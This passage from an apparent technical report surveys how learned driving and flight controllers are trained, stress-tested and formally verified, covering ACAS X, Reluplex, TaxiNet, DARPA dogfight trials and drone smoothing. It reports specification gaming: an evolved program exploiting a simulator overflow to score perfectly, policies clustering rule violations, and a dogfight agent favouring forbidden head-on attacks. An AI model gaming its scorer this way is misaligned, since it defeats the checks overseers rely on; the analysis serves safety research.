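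Raters can recognise an exception that nobody has listed. Xu and colleagues note, for example, that a car may reasonably leave part of the road to avoid an emergency, which a score like NAVSIM's would penalise heavily. However, ratings apply directly only to the scenes people have graded, whereas a written rule applies wherever the software can measure compliance. Raters could therefore complement the rules by looking for cases where they give the wrong answer.

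### Training a policy under rules

A rule can also act as a limit during training. In constrained reinforcement learning, the policy maximises its return while a second total, the cost, stays below a limit $c$:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi,R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi,C)\le c$$

$C$ might count red-light violations. A common method subtracts $\lambda C$ from the reward, raising $\lambda$ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it while the policy is under the limit. The designer chooses a tolerable rate of violations instead of a weight, and a rate is easier for the public to debate. But the limit applies to an average, so the policy could concentrate its violations at the junctions where they gain the most time. The formula for $C$ can also have gaps, like those in the red-light penalty in the Tartu simulator, that no value of $\lambda$ closes.

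Chen and colleagues tried a simpler approach, adding rule scores to a weighted reward. They trained a policy by imitation, continued with reinforcement learning under three different rewards, and tested the resulting policies in closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive.

| Training | Driving score | Successful routes | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| PDM score, predicted by the reward model | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
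| PDM score, calculated | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Calculated PDM score plus instructions and legality | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

The two added scores raised the driving score by 2.1 points. Chen and colleagues added them together, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from obeying the law and how much from following the route.

Legality has a weight of 2 out of 16 in this reward, and progress has 5. Running a red light lowers the reward by at most 0.125, which a 0.4 increase in the progress score would offset. Under a rulebook that placed red lights above progress, no gain in progress could justify running one. Comfort fell by almost three-quarters compared with imitation, although the reward includes a comfort term. That term uses the NAVSIM pass mark, which almost every plan meets, so it probably did little to encourage smooth driving.

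## Failure search and formal proof for aircraft and road controllers

Once engineers have written a rule as a formula, a computer can check a finished controller against it. In falsification, software searches for a scenario in which the controller breaks the rule. In formal proof, it tries to show that no such scenario exists within a stated range of conditions. Researchers have applied both methods to ACAS X, a family of systems that detect when two aircraft may collide and advise one of them how to manoeuvre.

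### How ACAS X chooses its advice

Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), the predecessor of ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that TCAS has performed very well but would give far more nuisance alerts as air traffic gets denser. ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X meant to replace TCAS, advises pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, also advises turns.

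The designers of ACAS X start with an encounter model and a set of costs. The encounter model gives the probability of each situation the aircraft might be in a moment later, for every possible advisory. The costs penalise unnecessary alerts slightly and near mid-air collisions heavily. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. A computer then works backwards from the end of the encounter. In simplified form, it calculates

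$$Q(s,a)=C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected total cost of issuing advisory $a$ in situation $s$. It is the immediate cost $C$ plus the later cost, averaged over the possible next situations $s'$ and assuming the best advice from then on. A table stores these values. In flight, the system looks up the current situation about once a second and issues the advisory with the lowest cost.

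Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a near collision and 5 for a turn advisory. If the chance of a near collision is 0.5 per cent without a turn and 0.1 per cent with one, the expected penalty is 50 points without an advisory and 15 with one, so the system advises a turn. If the chances are 0.04 and 0.01 per cent, the expected penalties are 4 and 6 points, so the system issues no advisory. The penalties therefore determine how much risk the system accepts to avoid a nuisance alert, as the crash penalty did in the audited driving rewards. Calculating the table involves no training, but an error in the penalties or the encounter model still leads to bad advice.

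### Replacing the table with neural networks

The raw tables need hundreds of gigabytes of memory, as Christensen, Stefani and colleagues note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). A horizontal table for ACAS Xu with about 180 times fewer entries still needs more than 2 gigabytes, but a current flight-management computer has 512 megabytes.

Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes, to reproduce the ACAS Xu table. Each network receives the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft, called the intruder, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, with lower scores being better. The advisories are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

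The networks could give faulty advice where the table's was correct. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that a network accepts a continuous range of inputs, so it could still fail in situations between those tested.

### Searching for the most likely near collision

If one simulated encounter in a million ends in a near collision, engineers need about a million random runs to see one. Adaptive stress testing makes the search more efficient by using reinforcement learning to control the surroundings of the system under test. It looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a near collision:

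$$\max\ \sum_t \log P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to a near mid-air collision}$$

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and it gives the learner a reward at every step. The simulator's models of sensors, aircraft and pilots are too complicated to control directly, so the search chooses the seeds for the simulator's random-number generators.

Suppose a near collision can result from one violent gust, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or from four slow pilot responses in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 5. Together, the four responses have a probability of 1 in 625, so the search ranks them first. If the model gave each slow response a probability of 1 in 20, the four together would have a probability of 1 in 160,000, and the gust would rank first. The ranking therefore depends on how well the designers modelled pilots.

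*Adaptive Stress Testing* describes a search for near collisions in encounters involving two and three aircraft equipped with ACAS X. The researchers were part of the team validating the system, and the US Federal Aviation Administration gave them prototypes to test. They also ran a differential search, which compares ACAS X with TCAS to find encounters that ACAS X handles worse. If TCAS avoids a near collision that occurs with ACAS X, engineers know that it was avoidable.

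ACAS X was one of the first uses of the method. Researchers have since applied it to flight-management systems, self-driving cars and language models, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because the learner may have missed some.

### Proving properties of the networks

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the ACAS Xu networks ought to have and built a tool, Reluplex, to prove or disprove them. One property concerns an intruder directly ahead. In words, the network must never advise "clear of conflict" (COC) in that situation. In symbols,

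$$\forall x\in D:\quad Q_{\text{COC}}(x)>\min_{a\ne\text{COC}}Q_a(x)$$

$D$ is the set of inputs that describe an intruder directly ahead, and $Q_a(x)$ is the cost the network gives to advisory $a$. The property holds if, for every input in $D$, some other advisory has a lower cost. Reluplex searches for an input in $D$ that violates the property. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property for every point in $D$, including those between simulated encounters.

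The difficulty comes from the network's nodes. Each node calculates a weighted sum $z$ and outputs $\max(0,z)$, so it is active when $z$ is positive and off otherwise. If the state of every node is known, the network reduces to linear equations that a standard method can solve. But 300 nodes have $2^{300}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$, possible combinations of states.

Reluplex avoids trying most combinations of node states. It starts with values that may break the $\max$ rule at some nodes, repairs these one at a time, and considers a node's two states separately only after repairing it five times. It also uses limits on the inputs to determine node states. For example, if a network calculates $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$ for inputs between 1 and 2, the first node must be active and the second inactive, so the output equals $x$ and cannot exceed 2. In the ACAS Xu networks, settling about a tenth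 of the nodes often determined the rest.

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the highest cost | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | proved for all |
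| Consistent advice in a particular region (six properties) | 1 each | proved for 4, false for 1, no answer for 1 |

Checking one of the properties about an intruder directly ahead took about 5 minutes of computing time per network, while checking one of the consistency properties took 50 hours for a single network.

The false consistency property was that if the aircraft are well separated vertically and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the network should either repeat that advisory or switch to "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither and its output differed from the table's. Earlier simulations had shown signs of this error, and the team planned to correct it by retraining the network.

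The 35 failures of the second property are harder to interpret. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable. Perhaps the written property was stricter than the designers wanted, which would make it a specification gap in the test. Or the designers may have relaxed the requirement after seeing the result. Reluplex can't distinguish between these explanations, because they concern what people intended.

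The proofs also have practical limits. Katz and colleagues don't claim an absolute guarantee because Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic, though it includes checks to keep the rounding errors small. Levy and Perl (*Bounding the Black Box*, 2026) consider such proofs intractable for networks with more than a few thousand nodes, and note that they require access to the network's parameters. These limits rule out proofs for the large camera-based networks in many current driving policies.

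### From the advice to the aircraft's motion

A proof about the network alone does not establish whether an aircraft that follows its advice will avoid the intruder. To establish that, engineers have to combine the choice of advisory with equations for the aircraft's motion in a model called a hybrid system. They can then derive the situations in which an advisory is safe.

Suppose two aircraft approach each other head-on in level flight, with the intruder 200 feet higher. The system advises the lower aircraft to climb at 25 feet per second, and its pilot takes 5 seconds to respond. If the aircraft reaches that climb rate at once, it has gained $25(t-5)$ feet after $t$ seconds. It is within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude when

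$$100\le 25(t-5)\le 300,\quad\text{or}\quad 9\le t\le 17$$

The climb is therefore safe if the aircraft pass in less than 9 seconds, when the lower one is still well below, or in more than 17 seconds, when it is well above. If they meet after 12 seconds, the lower aircraft will have climbed 175 feet and will pass 25 feet below the intruder. Engineers can check the table against these regions for situations where it advises a climb that the equations rule out.

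Jeannin and colleagues used a hybrid-system proof of this kind in 2015 and 2017 and found encounters in which an ACAS X advisory was unsafe under their assumptions. These encounters would not always end in a collision, because ACAS X reconsiders its advice about once a second and a later advisory might still separate the aircraft. The proof also depends on how quickly the pilot responds and what the intruder does. Katz and colleagues suggested combining this kind of analysis with Reluplex to check both the networks and the results of following the networks' advice.

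### Storing the network's mistakes

Christensen and colleagues use a different approach, called a safety net, which other researchers introduced in 2021. It keeps a small table of corrections beside each network:

1. Engineers train the network on every entry in the original table. Overfitting does no harm, because the network has only to memorise the table.
2. They run the finished network on every entry and store the correct advice wherever it was wrong.
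3. In flight, the system rounds the situation to the nearest entry. It uses the stored correction if there is one and the network's advice otherwise.

The result agrees with the original table at every entry, though a worse network needs a larger table of corrections. Christensen and colleagues, in their August 2026 paper, tested which network designs gave the smallest total size, using simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems.

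| System | Entries | Network correct | Networks | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| Vertical | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both would fit in the flight computer's 512 megabytes. However, Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 gibibytes needed for a much more detailed table. In the simplified systems, each entry needs only the number of the best advisory. A plain list with one byte per entry would take about 2 mebibytes (MiB) for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than either safety net. They estimate that more compact storage would reduce the vertical safety net to about 20 MiB. The horizontal version also fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, and the full ACAS Xu would have roughly 20,000 times as many entries for each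 network. Compression would matter much more there, but they haven't tested it at that scale.

The guarantee applies only at the table's entries. The original ACAS X interpolates between neighbouring entries, but this version rounds to one of them, so the two may give different advice between entries. The 2021 version proved agreement over continuous regions, but for a narrower set of situations.

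The safety net also reproduces any mistakes in the original table. If the designers set the penalty for an alert too high, the system will give no alert in exactly the situations where the table gives none. In Rushby's terms, it would be correct but not necessarily perfect.

### Measuring how close a controller came to failing

A search works better with a measure that distinguishes near failures from easy successes. Signal temporal logic provides one. Engineers use it to write requirements about how quantities change over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Each requirement assigns a trajectory a number called the robustness value, which is positive if the trajectory meets the requirement and negative if the trajectory violates it.

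For "always keep at least 5 metres from the vehicle ahead", the robustness value is the smallest margin at any moment:

$$\rho=\min_t\,(d_t-5)$$

Suppose a simulator records the distance once a second for four points.

| Time | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 12 m | 8 m | 5.5 m | 7 m |
| Margin | 7 m | 3 m | 0.5 m | 2 m |

The smallest margin is 0.5 metres, so $\rho=0.5$ and the car meets the requirement. If the vehicle ahead brakes a little harder and the third distance falls to 4 metres, $\rho$ becomes −1 and the search has found a failure. An earlier drop in $\rho$ from 3 to 0.5 would show that harder braking was bringing the car closer to a failure, which a pass-or-fail result would not show. For "eventually", $\rho$ is the largest margin instead of the smallest.

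The robustness value depends only on the worst moment, so a car that stays at 4 metres for a minute scores the same as one that is that close for only an instant. A simulator that records once a second can miss a closer approach between recordings. A car that never leaves its parking space also meets this requirement, so engineers need a second one that the car reach its destination.

### Boeing's taxiing aircraft

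TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from images from a camera on the right wing, and a hand-written controller steers towards the centreline. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested the system using the falsification toolkit VerifAI and a flight simulator.

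They varied the aircraft's starting position and direction, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline, so they changed the requirement to allow for this:

$$\text{eventually}_{[0,10]}\ \text{always}\ (\text{distance from centreline}\le 1.5)$$

The aircraft must come within 1.5 metres during the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. This version does not limit where the aircraft goes before then, so the aircraft could leave the runway for a few seconds and still pass. Fremont and colleagues counted departures from the runway separately.

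Failures were so common that random sampling was enough to find them. In more than 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met the requirement only 55 per cent of the time and left the runway in 9.1 per cent of runs. By plotting robustness values against the conditions, the researchers found several causes:

- In the early morning the light was dim, and the aircraft consistently failed to follow the centreline.
- About 1,450 metres along the runway, another runway crossed it and hid the markings. The aircraft veered off completely there.
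- On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image and TaxiNet's performance became erratic. When the researchers turned off shadows in the simulator, the problem disappeared.

They then repeated the failed runs using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network, not the steering controller, had caused all of these failures. In the terms used for the robotaxi at the red light, the failures were perception errors.

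To repair TaxiNet, the team retrained the network on new images from varied conditions, keeping the number of images the same.

| Version | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from more varied images. Concentrating on the crossing improved performance there but worsened it on the rest of the runway, and the aircraft still typically strayed several metres from the centreline at the crossing. In another experiment, the team added images to the randomly varied set and trained further. The share of successful runs rose from 82 to 85 per cent when the added images were of the same general kind, but fell to 73 per cent when they showed only the crossing.

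Fremont and colleagues call TaxiNet a simple prototype and say its remaining 14 per cent failure rate is clearly unacceptable for a safety-critical system. The team also retrained and tested it in the same simulator, over the same range of conditions, so the retrained versions might do worse on a real runway.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

Software that searches for failures in road traffic often controls another vehicle and is rewarded for causing a collision. The easiest way may be to ram the car under test from the side or from behind. Such a crash exposes no fault in that car's policy, much like most of the collisions that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined in recorded traffic.

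Unavoidable crashes are also poor training material. If the car loses about the same number of points whatever it does, the policy can't learn which action was better. It may learn only to drive so cautiously that it makes little progress.

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, published in June, therefore require every generated scenario to be solvable. In principle, a scenario $\phi$ is solvable if at least one policy can drive through it safely:

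$$\max_{\pi}J(\pi,\phi)\ge\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $\delta_{\text{safe}}$ is the lowest acceptable return. Nobody can try every policy, so the researchers use one hand-written driving policy that is given the future paths of all the other vehicles. A scenario counts as solvable if this policy avoids collisions and completes at least 85 per cent of the route.

For each recorded scene, a network proposes 32 paths for a threatening vehicle, and the expert driver tries to survive each one. The researchers then train the network to prefer paths the expert survived over paths it didn't. This reduced unsolvable scenarios from 606 to 20, or from about 4 per cent to 0.1 per cent of the total. The scenarios remained dangerous, as the average minimum time to collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds.

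These counts match the total number of proposed paths, 32 for each of 480 scenes. During training, the software picks the path most likely to cause a collision, so unsolvable scenarios may originally have made up more than 4 per cent of those the policy encountered.

The expert is an imperfect test of solvability. It can brake for a danger that no real driver could foresee, so some "solvable" scenarios may be impossible in practice. It also follows its lane and responds mainly by braking, so it may fail in a scenario that a driver could survive by swerving.

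Mei and colleagues trained driving policies on 382 scenes and tested them on another 98, with recorded traffic and with vehicles meant to cause collisions. The ranges show the variation between training runs.

| Training scenarios | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7 ± 2.7% | 40.3 ± 1.5% |
| Made to cause collisions | 16.0 ± 1.3% | 35.8 ± 2.0% |
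| Made to cause collisions, but solvable | 14.8 ± 2.6% | 33.3 ± 1.3% |
| Solvable and matched to the policy's weaknesses | 11.8 ± 1.8% | 31.4 ± 3.5% |

Making scenarios solvable lowered the average crash rate, but the gain is uncertain because the range of results overlaps with that for ordinary collision-seeking scenarios. The clearest improvement came from adding a network that predicts which scenarios the current policy will fail, and training on those more often. The policy's crash rate in recorded traffic then fell below 16 per cent after 41 per cent fewer training steps than with ordinary collision-seeking scenarios.

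The two ideas may depend on each other. A method that favours scenarios the policy is likely to fail would keep returning to impossible ones if nobody removed them. But Mei and colleagues tested the prediction network only with solvable scenarios, so we can't tell from their results how much each idea contributed to the combined gain.

Engineers need different scenarios for deciding whether to release a controller than for training it. A policy learns little from an unavoidable crash, but the crash would still hurt passengers, so engineers have to include it when they estimate total risk. For that estimate, the scenario's likelihood, which adaptive stress testing uses, is more relevant than whether an expert could have avoided the crash.

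### Training on corrected failures

Engineers can also search for the policy's mistakes in ordinary recorded scenes and train it to respond better. Sun, Luo and colleagues did this in *RefineDrive* (September 2026) with a planner trained by imitation on NAVSIM. They collected the plans that caused a collision or left the road, and the simulator identified when and where each failure happened. For each failed plan, they searched a collection of human trajectories for a similar one that was safe in that scene.

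Suppose a car turning right at a sensible speed clips the kerb. The human driver in the recording might have turned more slowly and taken a wider line. Copying that driver would change both speed and path, although only the path was wrong. A trajectory with the same speed and a slightly wider turn corrects only the mistake.

The researchers trained the planner to diagnose and correct failed plans. In the tests, the planner received only the usual camera image and motion data and had to produce a good plan directly.

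| Training | PDM score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 87.7 |
| Failures corrected with the recorded human trajectory | 88.2 |
| Failures corrected with a similar safe trajectory | 88.6 |
| Similar safe trajectory, then PDM score as reward | 91.1 |
| Similar safe trajectory, then layered reward | 91.7 |

The corrections alone added 0.9 points, and reinforcement learning added most of the rest. Using the PDM score as the reward made the planner cover more distance, but its score for avoiding collisions fell from 98.7 to 98.2 and its time-to-collision score from 95.9 to 94.9. Sun and colleagues avoided this with a layered reward:

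$$R=2F+(1-0.5F)\,S+0.25\,F\,P$$

$F$ is 1 if the plan avoids at-fault collisions, stays on the road and keeps enough time to collision, and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a graded safety score and $P$ is progress, both between 0 and 1. An unsafe plan scores at most 1 and a safe one at least 2, so, as in a rulebook, no amount of progress can make an unsafe plan score higher than a safe one.

When the outcome is uncertain, however, this reward still allows considerable risk. Suppose staying parked earns 2.5 points, a successful drive earns 2.75 and an unsafe plan earns 0.5. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected reward if one plan in nine is unsafe. This threshold is stricter than the PDM score's 5 crashes in 12 scenes, but still far above a tolerable crash rate.

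The evidence for minimal corrections themselves is modest. After reinforcement learning with the layered reward, planners corrected with similar trajectories scored 91.7, compared with 91.6 for those corrected with the recorded human driver's trajectory. The planners corrected with similar trajectories did better on safety but worse on progress. Sun and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so the 0.1 difference could be chance.

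The search for failures also covered only collisions and leaving the road. The researchers count a collision only if its NAVSIM score is 0, which would leave out collisions with fixed objects, since these score 0.5. On NAVSIM's extended measures, RefineDrive had the second-lowest scores for driving direction and lane keeping among the seven planners that Sun and colleagues compared. They don't report these scores for the planner before correction, so the training may not have caused the low scores. But the set of failures to correct would never have included a plan that drifts into the oncoming lane without hitting anything.

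### Missing requirements and conditions

Failure search and formal proof cannot find violations of a requirement that nobody wrote. For example, engineers could have proved that the software of the Airbus at Warsaw followed its written conditions for releasing the spoilers, but the proof would not have revealed the flaw in those conditions.

A search for landings that overrun the runway could have exposed the problem only if the engineers had let the simulator vary the tailwind, the bank angle and the depth of water on the runway. If every simulated runway had been dry, the wheels would have spun up soon after touchdown and released the spoilers. TaxiNet's tests had a similar limit. They varied the light, the weather and the starting position, but never placed another aircraft on the runway.

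## Flight experiments with learned pilots

Besides leaving things out, a simulator can miscalculate what it includes, and training or search may then favour controllers that trigger the error. A well-known example comes from a 1997 experiment by software researcher Robert Feldt on software for stopping aircraft after they land. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes the example as reported by Feldt, who is a co-author.

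### An arresting cable that recorded no force

The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a computer sets the brake pressure on the drums. Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to write the control program. The algorithm scores many candidate programs in a simulator, keeps the better ones, and combines and alters them to make the next generation. Like reinforcement learning, it searches for whatever scores well.

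According to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. When a program braked violently enough, the calculated force could overflow, meaning it was too large for the computer to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. These programs got a perfect score because they appeared to put no stress on the aircraft or its pilot.

The results Feldt published at the time were much worse. For *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (1998), Feldt evolved 80 programs and tested each on 10,000 combinations of aircraft mass and speed. A program failed a test if the aircraft ran past 335 metres, slowed at more than 2.8 g, or put too much force on the cable or hook. The best program failed 392 tests and the worst failed 3,609. *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (Feldt, 2002) concluded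 that the task had been too hard for the algorithm. The system was meant for a runway, although Lehman and colleagues place it on an aircraft carrier.

Both accounts could be true if Feldt found and fixed the overflow before running the published experiment. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers usually report only their final, successful experiments. But their account appeared about 20 years after the event, and the mechanism is unclear. They call it a floating-point overflow, but standard floating-point numbers become infinite when they get too large, while whole numbers can roll over to zero. Though plausible and first-hand, the story is weaker evidence than a documented experiment. Lehman and colleagues also chose it from 90 submissions for a collection of surprising results, so we can't use it to estimate how often such exploits occur.

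Feldt warned in his 1998 paper that the scoring software had to be free of errors, because every program depended on it. His results also exposed problems in the requirements. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (1999), he mapped the tests that 400 evolved programs failed. Some failures clustered because the requirements gave the maximum hook force only for certain combinations of mass and speed. He suggested asking the customer whether the limit should instead vary continuously with both. No program exceeded the cable's limit, so a weaker and cheaper cable might have been enough.

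### A 5–0 win in simulated dogfights

In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between programs flying simulated F-16 fighters one against one at close range. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) explains that DARPA held the contest to reduce the risk of later flights with real aircraft. The entries ranged from hand-written rules to end-to-end learning, and DARPA selected eight finalists. The paper describes one finalist's agent, which switched between several policies as the fight developed. Each policy was trained with reward shaping for a different part of a fight.

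The winning agent, from the company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. An agent that wins 55 per cent of independent fights has a 5 per cent chance of winning five in a row, so the score alone doesn't establish a large advantage. The agent also received exact data on its opponent's position from the simulator, whereas the pilot had to keep the opponent in sight through a virtual-reality headset.

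The agent relied heavily on head-on gun attacks. American training rules forbid these attacks because the aircraft may collide. A reward that counts only the outcome of a fight, such as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a collision, can easily favour them.

| Tactic | Win | Loss | Collision | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on gun attack | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.6 |
| Turning to get behind the opponent | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.4 |

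Training would favour the head-on attack, although one in 20 such attacks ends in a collision. In this example, the penalty for a collision would have to exceed 5 points for training to favour the alternative.

Whether this reward has a specification gap depends on its purpose. In war, a commander might accept the risk of a head-on attack. In a practice fight, losing does no damage because nobody fires live ammunition, but a collision could still kill both pilots. The agent would therefore need a different reward, or an additional limit, before it could practise against people.

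### Learned agents in a real F-16

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme moved its AI agents from simulation to flight in early December 2022, according to *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (DARPA, 2023). The agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 also called VISTA, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Two pilots sat in the cockpit to monitor the aircraft and switch between agents.

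The X-62A made 21 test flights by September 2023, some of them against an F-16 with a human pilot. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* describes how the test team began with defensive manoeuvres and later flew the two aircraft nose to nose. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) gives speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. If two aircraft closed at that speed, they would cover the last 2,000 feet in just over a second, leaving a safety pilot little time to react.

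Defense News reports that the pilots never had to take over. This is good evidence that the agents did nothing obviously dangerous on those flights, but they could have broken rules without giving the pilots a reason to intervene. For example, an agent that briefly came 200 feet closer than the agreed minimum distance might not have alarmed anyone.

The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, or about 4,800 per flight. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the agents daily, updating the software overnight and flying it the next morning. If one version had made all 21 flights under similar conditions, the calculation behind the rule of three would put its rate of takeovers below about 13 per cent per flight, with 95 per cent confidence. For a version that flew only once, the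 same calculation gives an almost uninformative upper limit of 95 per cent.

Frequent changes are reasonable in an experiment with pilots on board to take over, but they would be harder to justify in the uncrewed aircraft that may follow. DARPA continued the flights in 2024, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* says the tests will inform the design of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a type of military drone. The US Air Force expects to field more than a thousand of these drones within a decade.

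Other air forces are running similar tests. In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew its Gripen E fighter three times with an agent from the German company Helsing. The agent manoeuvred the aircraft in practice combat at long range and told the pilot on board when to fire. Three flights can show that the agent works in a real fighter, but they say very little about rare failures. (A widely repeated 2023 story about an American military drone that attacked its own operator described a thought experiment, not a test.)

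### Why small drones shake

Researchers can fly small drones far more often than fighter jets, so they can compare training objectives in flight. One common fault is rapid oscillation of the motors. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) studied this fault in controllers for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The pilot requests a rate of rotation, and the policy sets the motors to produce it. The simplest reward is the negative of the tracking error, the difference between the requested and actual rates.

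This reward gives no credit for steady motors. Suppose one policy switches a motor between 20 and 80 per cent power at every step and keeps the tracking error at 0.5 degrees per second, while another holds the motor at 50 per cent and has an error of 0.6. The first policy gets more reward, although on a real drone it would waste power and overheat the motors.

Mysore and colleagues saw the same tendency in a much simpler task, where the ideal action was to move exactly the remaining distance to a target. The learned policies tended to make large moves in either direction, so they kept overshooting. The researchers also found that networks seem more prone to this when they can issue commands much faster than the vehicle can respond.

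Their remedy, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), subtracts two penalties from the training objective $J$:

$$J^{\text{CAPS}}=J-\lambda_T\lVert\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\rVert-\lambda_S\lVert\pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\rVert$$

The first penalty grows when the policy $\pi$ chooses very different actions at successive moments. The second grows when the policy's action in situation $s_t$ differs from its action in $\bar s_t$, a slightly altered copy, which discourages strong reactions to sensor noise. The weights $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_S$ set the strength of each penalty.

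In the motor example, the switching policy changes its command by 0.6 at every step. If $\lambda_T=0.5$ and $J$ is the negative of the error, the switching policy's total falls from −0.5 to −0.8, so the steady policy, which stays at −0.6, now scores higher.

The researchers then flew the trained controllers on a real drone. They compared them with a conventional hand-tuned controller and with the best agent from Neuroflight, an earlier project that had tried to produce smooth flight with a complicated reward. Lower numbers are better in every column, and the last column measures rapid variation in the motor commands.

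| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.30 |
| First penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Second penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| Both penalties (CAPS) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS used 79 per cent less current than Neuroflight and reduced roughness by 96 per cent. Training was also more reliable. All ten CAPS agents were fit to fly, compared with only a handful of Neuroflight's. CAPS's tracking error was almost 80 per cent larger than Neuroflight's, but Mysore and colleagues considered it acceptable for real flight.

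The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties, because CAPS and Neuroflight also used different rewards. The cleanest comparison would have been with a policy trained on tracking error alone, but the researchers made that comparison only in simulation. Such a policy would probably have been unsafe to fly.

Removing the oscillation exposed another gap. In simulation, the smooth policies tracked the pilot's requests with less than 20 per cent of peak motor power. The real drone needed about 30 per cent to counteract gravity, which the simulator did not fully represent. The drone could fly stably only after the researchers added a reward for minimum thrust.

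Smoothing a trained policy's commands with a filter is simpler than changing the policy, but it can impair control. Mysore and colleagues tried several filters in their simple task. Some caused slight overshooting, and one caused a complete loss of control. The policy had learned how the system responds to unfiltered commands, and filtering changed that response.

### A safety monitor that can take over

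Runtime assurance also changes what a policy can do after training. A monitor watches the aircraft while the learned controller flies, and a simpler controller takes over only if the aircraft is about to break a safety limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) notes that the same arrangement can supervise human pilots or complex controllers whose safety is hard to verify.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance is a good example. Ordinary warning systems tell the pilot to pull up, whereas the automatic system does it. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) argues that the recovery should use the strongest manoeuvre allowed and that the aircraft's closest approach to the ground should match a set buffer. In other words, the system should wait until the last moment at which it can still recover with the required clearance. One can write the switching condition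 as

$$\min_{t\ge0}\left[h(t)-h_{\text{terrain}}(t)\right]\le h_{\text{buff}}$$

Here $h(t)$ is the altitude the aircraft would have at time $t$ if the recovery began now, $h_{\text{terrain}}(t)$ is the height of the ground below it according to a stored map, and $h_{\text{buff}}$ is the buffer.

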